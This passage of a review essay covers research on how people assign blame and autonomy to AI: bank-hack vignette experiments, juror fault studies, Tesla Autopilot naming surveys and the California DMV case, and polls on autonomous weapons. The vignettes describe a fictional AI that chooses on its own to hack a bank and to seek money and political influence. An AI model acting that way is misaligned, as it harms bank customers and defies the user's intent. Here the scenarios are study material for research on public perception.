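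The researchers also had no planned sample size. They judged 122 participants to be enough because the estimated effect had barely changed over the last fifteen. But one more person can hardly change an estimate based on more than a hundred, so a stable estimate may still be imprecise.

Other studies provide some support for the effect on the AI's own responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), participants assigned an AI more responsibility for an artwork when the description presented it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), reports that agentive wording can raise an AI's perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes.

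In a much larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 American adults several pages of articles explaining language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. Across the two technologies, the results favoured no effect of wording on any of the three rankings or on fear of losing control of AI. For language models alone, the result for the AI's ranking was inconclusive.

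The two findings are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of background reading and then asked about other incidents, while Petersen and Almor changed the description of the incident that participants judged. A headline could affect how readers judge one accident without changing their view of who should be held responsible for harm caused by AI in general.

Students in both of Petersen and Almor's groups held the company, Health A.I., most responsible, at around 70 out of 100. On this evidence, a jury of these students would probably find against the company however newspapers worded the story.

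### A bank hack with three degrees of autonomy

Carro and Lagnado changed what the AI did, not just how the story described it. They ran five studies with about 690 British and American adults recruited through Prolific. In the basic story, a "powerful, multipurpose AI" breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame, and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

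The first study had 50 participants. In its scenario, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to rob the bank. Participants rated the AI 80 for causality and 78 for blame, and Brown 42 and 45. Because each participant rated both parties, Carro and Lagnado used a variant of Cohen's d that divides the average gap between the two parties' ratings by the spread of individual gaps. The result was 0.78 for causality and 0.66 for blame.

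The second study compared three versions of the story, which correspond closely to taking steps without approval, choosing the means to a given goal, and pursuing a goal that nobody set. Between 50 and 60 people read each version.

| Brown's part in the story | AI's causality | Brown's causality | AI's blame | Brown's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He orders the AI to break into the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
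| He asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| He mentions his political plans, and the AI seeks money to gain influence | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants rated the AI higher for causality (d = 0.66) and blame (d = 0.86) when it chose the means itself than when it followed orders. Blame for Brown fell by more than blame for the AI rose (d = 1.36), but his conduct also changed, from ordering a robbery to making a vague request. The AI's higher ratings are better evidence about the effect of autonomy, because the AI carries out the same hack in both versions.

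Giving the AI its own goal hardly changed its causality and blame scores any further (d of 0.05 and 0.01), although with groups this small the study could have missed a difference of about 0.4. Participants therefore distinguished a system that obeys from one that improvises, but the study found no evidence that they distinguished one that improvises from one that seeks power. Specialists who worry about misalignment regard that second distinction as very important. Brown still scored 49 for blame, although he had only talked about his plans.

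The study is an indirect test of whether people confuse capability with autonomy, because the AI is equally powerful in every version. Still, people who read about a very capable system following criminal orders mainly blamed the criminal. In such a case they would presumably want user liability and rules on use, and they would presumably focus more on the AI and its makers if the system had chosen the crime.

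However, even the obedient AI scored 47 out of 100 for blame, which is a lot for a tool. Participants may have been blaming the AI as shorthand for its developer, which this story didn't mention.

### The same act by a person

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gives the instructions and Brown hacks the bank. Comparing the answers with those from the second study shows how people judge an AI and a human in the same role.

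| Role in the hack | Blame when the AI has the role | Blame when Brown has the role | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the bank on explicit orders | 47 | 87 | 1.51 |
| Hacks the bank by choice after a vague request | 74 | 94 | 0.94 |
| Orders the hack | 57 | 87 | 0.99 |
| Makes the vague request | 26 | 50 | 0.73 |

The human scored higher in every role. The gap was widest for obeying an order, perhaps because readers assumed that Brown could refuse and the AI could not, which is roughly Carro and Lagnado's explanation. If so, participants thought a highly capable AI had less autonomy than a person doing the same thing. Conflation would predict the opposite, although the comparison was with a human and not with a weaker AI.

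The comparison is flawed because participants were not randomly assigned to read about the AI hacker or the human one. They came from separately recruited samples, with average ages of about 38 and 45. The swapped story is also odd, since the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign. But the differences are large and consistent, and they suggest that "the AI told me to" would be a poor defence. People who think this way would want human wrongdoers to remain liable even when an AI took part.

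### Adding the developer

The fourth study gave the developer a part in the story. About 80 participants read each of two versions. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer knew from testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Brown made a vague request, the developer skipped adequate security tests, and Brown went out for groceries while the AI worked.

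Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, with scores of 78 and 82. When the AI chose the crime, they gave it a blame score of 68 and Brown only 36. The AI's scores were about the same as in the second study. In the version with explicit orders, for example, it scored 49, compared with 47 before. If participants had been using the AI as shorthand for its developer, they should have blamed it less once they could blame the developer directly. They didn't, so they seem to have meant the AI itself.

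After the vague request, naming the developer was associated with a drop in Brown's blame score from 50 to 36 (p = .044) and in his causality score from 51 to 38 (p = .040), both about 0.4 in Cohen's d. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor reduces the responsibility assigned to other humans but not to the AI. The statistics support this less clearly, because the AI's scores also fell, by a Cohen's d of around 0.2, and the difference between Brown's drop and the AI's was not significant. The scores also come from separate samples that read somewhat different stories, although the shopping trip should, if anything, have made Brown look worse.

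The fifth study suggests another explanation, that people may blame the user less whenever the story has more suspects. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interprets Brown's request and plans the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carries it out. This added no human to the story, yet Brown's blame after the vague request was only 28.

If so, people's demands for liability will depend partly on whom a story or survey question mentions. Leaving out the developer could make user liability look more attractive. The high scores for the developer suggest support for making a company pay when it ignores or skips safety tests, but they do not show whether people would make a careful company pay too.

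Participants' views on necessity also favour suing the developer. When Brown had ordered the robbery, they rated the chance that the loss would have happened without him at 59 out of 100, but at only 29 without the developer. In the second study, whose story had no developer, participants had rated the chance without Brown at 24. Perhaps the rating rose to 59 because participants reasoned that once such a system was on the market, some other criminal would have used it.

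Participants judged the AI's agentic tool more causal than its language model, 78 to 69 (d = 0.34, p = .026), and more blameworthy, 79 to 70 (d = 0.30, p = .039), but only after the vague request. When Brown ordered the hack, the causality scores were 57 and 52, a difference that could easily be chance.

One company often supplies a language model while another builds an agent around it, so this result might support placing more liability on the agent's builder. But the tool carried out the final act, and earlier research with humans found that people tend to blame whoever does that. The story also describes the tool as acting "autonomously", even though the language model was directing it. The study therefore cannot show whether participants were reacting to the tool's autonomy, its closeness to the harm, or the word "autonomously".

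### From blame to payment

Neither Petersen and Almor nor Carro and Lagnado asked participants whether they supported a law, a penalty or compensation. Applying their results to liability therefore assumes that people want the party they blame to pay. Neither experiment distinguished developers from deployers.

Nguyen and colleagues come closer to testing that assumption. Their 199 American participants, all with university degrees, acted as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript or an AI system that deletes business files. They divided the legal fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, and 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. Participants who thought everyday AI systems could plan and control themselves were hardly more likely to do so (correlation 0.12), which counts against anthropomorphism as the main reason.

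The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical first answers to the manuscript case, assigning 15% of the fault to the AI, gave different second answers.

| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
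| Participant who moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Participant who kept the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault. Based on these three second answers, a victim who lost $100,000 would be entitled to $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000 respectively.

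After the AI was removed from the list, the victim or the user received a larger share of the fault in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Much of that increase is arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's share. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still moved extra fault to the victim or user. Some people may simply have changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list. Even so, blaming the AI does not reliably lead people to demand that the company behind it pay.

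In a final round, participants could see how their percentages would convert to dollars under different legal rules. Few changed their verdicts in ways that mattered. Where a rule made compensation jump at some level of fault, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold. People apparently assigned fault without aiming for a particular payment, which supports the assumption that blame influences payment more than payment influences blame.

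Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect the full award from any careless deployer or user, so that a victim would not go uncompensated when blame moves from the AI to a user who cannot pay. They acknowledge that this would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. They did not ask their jurors whether they would support such a law.

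## Drivers who took Autopilot for self-driving

Unlike a juror's blame rating, a driver's belief about a car's autonomy can be marked right or wrong, because engineers and regulators share a standard for how much of the driving a car does by itself. A driver overestimates a car's autonomy if they think it can drive without supervision when, by that standard, it can't.

### The levels of driving automation

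The standard, SAE's J3016, dates from 2014 and sorts cars into six levels. The table follows the summary in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the driving |
| 1 | Helps with one part, such as speed or steering | Everything else |
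| 2 | Helps with several parts at once, such as speed and steering | Watches the road and stays actively engaged |
| 3 | All the driving, including watching the road | Stands by to take over |
| 4 | All the driving, but only in certain places or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | All the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

The SAE levels rank cars by how much they need a person, not by how well they drive. A slow shuttle that travels around one city centre with nobody at the wheel is Level 4. A car that steers, brakes and changes lanes smoothly at motorway speed is Level 2 if somebody has to watch the road. SAE's chart, reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), uses the words "you are driving" for Level 2, even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering.

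The driver has to watch because a Level 2 system can fail without warning. In IIHS road tests, lane-keeping systems had trouble on hills and curves and where lanes begin or end (Teoh, 2019, *Driving Automation Research Program*). Suppose a system needs the driver to step in once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure). Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year could go a month at a time without incident, but would still have to step in about twelve times a year, at unpredictable moments. If engineers made the system ten times as reliable, the car would be much more capable but still Level 2. The driver would have to step in about once a year, and would probably find it harder to keep watching.

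Even attentive people can miss these moments. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system, after giving half of them a short lesson on the dashboard icons. Most of those without the lesson struggled to tell from the dashboard when lane centring had stopped working. Many of those who had the lesson could tell, but they often couldn't explain why it had stopped.

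### Five names and nothing else

In 2018 IIHS ran a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 products, chosen at random from five, without brands or descriptions, and asked whether various activities would be safe while each system was on. About 800 people answered for each name.

| Share who thought it safe | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
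|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger | 68% | 60% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| Hands off the steering wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 31% | 29% | 25% |
| Talking on a cellphone | 34% | 26% | 27% | 26% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist for taking one's hands off the wheel is hard to explain by chance, since the margin of error with groups this large is roughly 5 points. The 4-point gap between the same two names for looking at scenery could be chance, although IIHS lists scenery among the activities where Autopilot was substantially ahead.

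The belief that looking away is safe is a better measure of overestimated autonomy than the hands-off result, which received the most attention. All Level 2 systems require drivers to watch the road, but the rules about hands differ between products. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Drivers who judged by the names alone thought letting go was safer with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, although the designs suggested the opposite.

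Texting, watching a video and napping are clearer errors at Level 2, because all three take the driver's eyes off the road. The name "Autopilot" was associated with 6 or 7 more people in every hundred thinking it safe to text, and about 3 more thinking it safe to nap. Those differences matter on a public road. But 94% of people rejected a nap, which a car that drove itself would allow, so very few can have thought Autopilot was fully self-driving. The answers also reflect a general dislike of distraction, since about a third of drivers wouldn't even call it safe to talk with a passenger.

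Because IIHS assigned the names at random, something about the word "Autopilot" must have caused the difference, though perhaps not its meaning. By 2018 Autopilot had been in the news for years, and many respondents would have connected it with Tesla without being told. Tesla's reputation for advanced cars may have partly shaped their answers, and reports of fatal crashes may have pushed them the other way.

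The survey also provides little information about owners. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports that only a limited proportion of respondents had used any driver-assistance system, and fewer still had driven a car with Level 2 features. The respondents were much like the readers in the Corion experiments who were told about the assistant's feelings and had to guess at its autonomy.

Other surveys from the same period found that the confusion extended beyond one product. The consumer group Which? (2019) reported a 2018 survey for two safety organisations in which more than half of British drivers thought they could already buy a car that drives itself. In an American survey by AAA, the motoring association, also in 2018, 40% expected that systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves. That is far more than the 6% who would nap with Autopilot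 on. Apparently many people will say that a car can drive itself but would not trust their lives to it, which is a reason to ask people what they would do as well as what they believe.

### California's law and its case against Tesla

AAA's local clubs cited its figure to the California legislature in support of a bill on misleading names. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* (2022) records no known opposition. The governor signed the bill in September 2022. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022) requires sellers to give buyers a notice of what a Level 2 feature can and cannot do. It also forbids names and marketing that would "lead a reasonable person to believe" that the feature makes the car autonomous, which in California means Level 3 or above, or that the feature has functions it lacks. The law therefore treats overstating autonomy and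 overstating capability as separate wrongs, and uses SAE's definition of Level 2 to determine when the first has occurred.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened an investigation into Tesla in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

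An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge thought "Autopilot" was misleading, because a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car doesn't need constant attention, but not "unambiguously false". The judge called "Full Self-Driving" simply false. Tesla argued that the sentence about trips described what the company intended to build, but the sentence was in the present tense.

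The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a permanent stay on the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before its dealer licence was at risk. Tesla dropped the name from its Californian marketing, having already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that there would be no suspension.

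Tesla has nevertheless asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The suit appears to have still been pending in late 2026.

Private buyers have had less success than the DMV. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California buyers sue Tesla together over its claim that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not rule on whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. The DMV could win by showing that Tesla's wording would mislead a reasonable person, but the buyers also had to show that they had all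 seen it.

Tesla went further in Europe than California required. By October 2026, its European websites called the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), while the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April, saying that a car using it "is not self-driving".

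### Did owners know better?

Tesla's main defence is that its customers were never misled. It argues in a court filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It adds that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor.

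This is a fair objection to the IIHS survey as evidence about owners, who have a manual, on-screen warnings and hours of experience, while the respondents were given only a name. Some direct evidence also supports Tesla. After German regulators suggested in 2016 that the name Autopilot was misleading, Tesla commissioned a survey of 675 German owners. Fortune (2016) reported that the vast majority understood that the driver must stay in control at all times.

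But an owner can know the rule and still think the car makes it unnecessary. The German result shows that owners could repeat what Tesla expected of them, but it doesn't show how closely they thought they had to watch the road.

Evidence from Tesla's own side in the Californian case is more damaging. In a poll by an expert the company hired, the systems' names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek's coverage is openly hostile to Tesla, and "at least partly confused" could cover anything from a wrong guess about traffic lights to a belief that the car needs no driver. But Tesla had a strong incentive to commission a poll that helped its case, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower.

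A crash with Autopilot on is not enough to show that the driver thought the car could drive itself. IIHS describes a Tesla that drove under a lorry's trailer in Florida in March 2019, killing its driver, with Autopilot on and no hands detected on the wheel. The driver may have believed the car could drive itself, or may have known it couldn't and become distracted. Streetsblog SF (2021) notes that even the best-informed drivers can grow complacent about automation. If complacency is the larger problem, correcting drivers' beliefs will prevent only some of the crashes.

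On balance, Tesla is probably right that most owners knew they had to supervise the car, but the DMV was still right to object to the names. If even a tenth of drivers misunderstood, that would be dangerous at 70 miles an hour.

### What a new name leaves unchanged

The DMV's remedy addressed how Tesla described its cars and did not change how they steered, braked or responded to inattentive drivers. The agency's director, Steve Gordon, said in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* that the state wanted Tesla "to properly brand these vehicles".

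The IIHS figures give a rough idea of how much a better name could help. If Autopilot had been called something like Driving Assistant Plus, the share of people who thought texting safe might have fallen from 16% to about 10%. That would be a worthwhile gain at little cost, but about one driver in ten would still hold the mistaken belief. The survey did not include the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", in which only the word in brackets counters the impression that the car drives itself.

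Safety bodies have also proposed changes to the car. Years before the California law, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes, recommended that Tesla limit what the system could do and monitor drivers' attention more strictly. In October 2021 the board's head, Jennifer Homendy, complained that Tesla had not responded. She also called the name misleading, but treated the possibility of misuse as a design flaw that the company had to fix. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* likewise argues that Level 2 cars need to monitor drivers, usually with sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver.

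A driver-monitoring requirement is an autonomy rule because it limits how far the car may go without a person's attention. It works on drivers who misunderstand the system and on drivers who are merely bored, so regulators don't need to know which problem is more common. A naming rule governs what a seller says, and doesn't fit any of the three kinds of rule described earlier. It can help only people who would otherwise have believed the seller.

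Training is another option. More than half of the respondents in the survey that Streetsblog SF described were willing to take a driver's education course on automation. The brief lesson in the IIHS experiment helped people notice when lane centring had switched off, which gives some reason to expect a course to help, though some of those who said they were willing may not give up an afternoon to attend.

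### Too much trust instead of too much fear

The Corion experiments and the Autopilot survey seem to have found opposite effects. Reading that an office assistant chose its own goals made people slightly more worried about AI, but hearing a name that suggested autonomy made drivers more relaxed.

The most likely reason is that people were imagining different degrees of autonomy. A self-driving car chooses how to reach a destination that its passenger has set. Nobody in these surveys had reason to think a Tesla might prefer a different destination. Corion, by contrast, abandoned its calculations to read about the wind. People stop supervising a machine when they overestimate how well it can carry out their wishes unsupervised, but they have reason to supervise it more if they suspect it has wishes of its own.

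Autonomy and ability are also harder to separate in a car than in an assistant, because a car that can drive unsupervised is one that drives well enough to be left alone. Officials and journalists tend to use one word for both. The DMV condemned "false claims about vehicle capabilities", and Lahucik (2019), in *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety*, wrote that the names made systems sound "more capable" than they were. This wording caused no problems in California, where the law refers to SAE's levels. But the overlap between autonomy and ability means the IIHS survey cannot show conflation in the strict sense. The interviewers never described how well the systems drove, so a driver who thought texting was safe may have assumed the system was skilled and inferred that it was autonomous, or may have taken the name literally.

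None of these surveys asked whether confused drivers wanted different laws. A later IIHS survey found that drivers seemed to prefer features that keep them engaged, so they may not oppose driver monitoring as a nuisance. The demand for California's naming law came from consumer groups and motoring clubs that understood the levels of automation. They wanted a rule because the public was confused, and there is no sign that this confusion distorted the rule they asked for.

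The finding that best applies to chatbots is that a product's name can change how much supervision people think it needs, at least when they know little else about it. An office worker who hears that a program is an "agent" might stop checking its output for the same reason that a driver looks away from the road. The size of the effect may differ, since a mistake in a spreadsheet feels less dangerous than one on a motorway and people may be more willing to take the risk. The survey also provides no evidence about fear of systems with their own aims, because that issue doesn't arise with cars.

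The error would also be harder to measure with chatbots. A driver who thinks it is safe to nap in a Level 2 car is wrong, whatever the model or the road, but a chatbot's autonomy depends on its settings, so the same belief about it could be right for one user and wrong for another.

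## Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Surveys about weapons usually describe a system's autonomy and then ask whether governments should ban such systems. A respondent who says yes has not necessarily confused autonomy with capability, because the question is about autonomy. It is less clear whether people object to the autonomy itself or to something they associate with it, such as mistakes or destructive power.

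### Who selects the target

The usual American definition comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Status |
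|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A pilot at a distance, who also decides when to fire | Remotely operated |
| "Fire and forget" guided missile | An operator, before launch. The missile then steers itself to the target | Semi-autonomous |
| Automatic defence against incoming missiles | The system, while an operator watches and can stop it | Autonomous, with supervision |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives onto its target | The weapon, which searches for enemy radar after launch | Autonomous |

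*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) gives the Harpy as an example and notes that the people who launched it can no longer stop it once it has found a matching target. The Harpy needs little intelligence because it only has to recognise a radar signal. A remotely piloted drone can have far better sensors and software, even though a person still chooses what it hits.

The same drone can also be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its orders. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a target an operator can select, but not a model of tank. A drone sent after one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear how the department interprets this distinction, for instance when a drone's own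 computer vision picks out the formation.

The directive does not ban any of these weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the previous version did not require one either. The current version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these approvals.

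### A survey that briefs people first

Few people have thought much about target selection, so their answers to survey questions about it may be guesses if they are given no background information. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs respondents and presents arguments for and against each proposal before asking for their opinion. Experts from each side of the debate review the material. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults, conducted online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents came from panels that people choose to join, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The stated margin of error of 3 points assumes that these volunteers answer as a random sample would.

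One proposal was for the United States to work towards an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to inspect members' arsenals. Respondents read that AI could still do the searching and aiming, but a person would have to make the decision to fire. The proposal restricts autonomy but not capability, so this is one of the cleanest questions the public has been asked about an autonomy rule.

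| Argument about the treaty | Share who found it convincing |
|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate on their own are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands of civilians | 81% |
| Against: AI weapons will be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and enemies may build them anyway | 60% |
| Against: existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets | 64% |
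| For: nobody will know how well they work until they are in a war, and an enemy might hack them | 74% |

After hearing arguments from both sides, 74% favoured working for the treaty, including 75% of Republicans, 77% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Since 81% found the first argument convincing and 60% the second, at least 41% found both convincing.

The figure is less impressive next to the rest of the survey, which found 74% to 80% support for three rules on AI that makes decisions about things like loans and medical coverage, and for two rules on deepfakes. A good part of the support for the treaty may therefore reflect a general willingness to regulate AI. But opinion on the treaty may also have more specific causes. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports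 that support for the treaty fell from 81% in March 2024, while support for the other proposals moved by four points at most.

The survey also can't show which feature of the weapons people disliked. The most popular argument combined weapons acting on their own, weapons making mistakes (such as firing on their own side) and a swarm big enough to devastate a city. The briefing did not specify whether the treaty would cover automatic missile defences, which have to fire faster than a person can decide. Some supporters might have hesitated if it had.

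### Is Replicator an autonomous weapons programme?

Replicator is a Defense Department programme to field large numbers of cheap drones. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program for Public Consultation's summary of the survey, and the press release both say the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons under Replicator since 2023. Neither gives evidence about who selects the drones' targets, which determines whether they count as autonomous under the department's directive. A drone that takes off, navigates and spots possible targets by itself is still semi-autonomous if an operator has to choose which target it attacks.

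The claim could be right about some of the drones. But "autonomous" often describes aircraft that fly themselves, and a programme to buy autonomous drones may not involve letting them decide whom to kill. The summary and the press release blur that distinction for the journalists and congressional staff who read them. The questionnaire never mentions Replicator, so the claim cannot have affected the 74%.

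### Protecting troops and working better

In an early survey, conducted in 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American respondents opposed autonomous weapons (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2013). Opposition was higher among people with military ties and highest among active-duty troops, which is hard to reconcile with the view that opposition comes from ignorance of war.

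Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested whether opposition depends on what the weapons are for. In his experiment, one group was asked a plain question, and 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups first read about circumstances in which the weapons would protect American troops, or were told whether the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that opposition depends on context, though he used a convenience sample, not a representative one.

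The result mattered because of the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Campaigners for a ban had argued that public revulsion counted under this clause, but Horowitz thought it was too early to say so.

Carpenter objected in the Duck of Minerva blog post *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but no reasons to dislike them, such as the risk of civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz answered that he already knew people were opposed and wanted to see how firm the opposition was. His method is a sensible way to test that, but it doesn't show much about where opinion would settle after a debate in which people hear both sides. The Maryland survey comes closer to such a debate, and most of its respondents still wanted a ban.

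Carpenter added that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. The figure is puzzling because 48% were opposed to begin with, and both scholars agree that the favourable information reduced opposition.

Horowitz also pointed out that people who oppose autonomous weapons in any poll may be objecting to weapons in general. A pacifist, for example, would reject piloted weapons too. To isolate opposition to autonomy, a researcher has to ask about a similar weapon under human control for comparison.

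Films may also influence public opinion. In 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter ran a survey experiment on whether science fiction affects attitudes to "killer robots", and their title summarizes the result as "Yes and No". Robots in films often turn on their makers, whereas the Harpy only attacks radar, as it was built to do. People who oppose autonomous weapons because of films may be picturing a stronger form of autonomy than the one the treaty would ban.

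### The machine's errors or the machine's choice

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka made the comparison that Horowitz's point requires. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village with either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose computer program chose it. Participants said which drone the commander should use. Some also read how often each kind of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents.

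Only 7% of those who read nothing about errors chose the autonomous drone. The paper reports the other results as odds ratios, which can be converted to percentages. A share of 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Multiplying that by an odds ratio of 2.01 gives odds of 0.15, which is a share of 0.15/1.15, or 13%. The same calculation produced the other percentages in the table, so they are approximate.

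| What participants read about the risk of hitting civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.24 (could be chance) | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. People evidently assume the machine is worse at the job unless told otherwise. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

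This experiment also comes closest so far to the test for conflation set out earlier, because the program's autonomy stays the same while its accuracy improves relative to the pilot's. Participants became much more willing to use the autonomous drone when it was more accurate. If they had treated ability as a sign that a machine was getting out of human control, they should have become more worried. Accuracy is reassuring in a way that greater firepower would not be, and participants were choosing a drone for one mission rather than choosing a law. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public fears machines simply for being capable.

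Concern about errors explains only part of the preference for human pilots. When the two drones were equally accurate, about 87% of participants chose the pilot, although someone who cared only about errors would have had no reason to prefer either. That figure exaggerates how strongly participants felt, because they had to pick one and even a faint preference for a human would produce a lopsided result. The last row of the table is better evidence of a firm objection. About a third of participants still chose the human pilot when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of them may not have believed the statistics, but the rest were apparently willing to accept more deaths to have a human make the decision.

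The researchers looked for the source of that objection and found two common arguments less important than campaigners suppose. The first is that nobody can be held responsible for what the machine does. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. Telling participants in the main experiment that officers would answer for unlawful deaths also had no detectable effect. The second argument is that being killed by a machine is undignified. On that question, 71% saw no difference between the drones, although 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical.

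The order is different when pollsters ask opponents for their reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66% of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about malfunctions. Respondents could easily select a moral reason because they didn't have to give anything up for it. The choice between two drones involved a trade-off, and many people then put fewer civilian deaths first.

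Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, used two surveys to sort opinions on autonomous weapons by whether people held them as moral convictions and whether they cared about the weapon's nature or its results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether civilians would be safer, which is also a moral concern.

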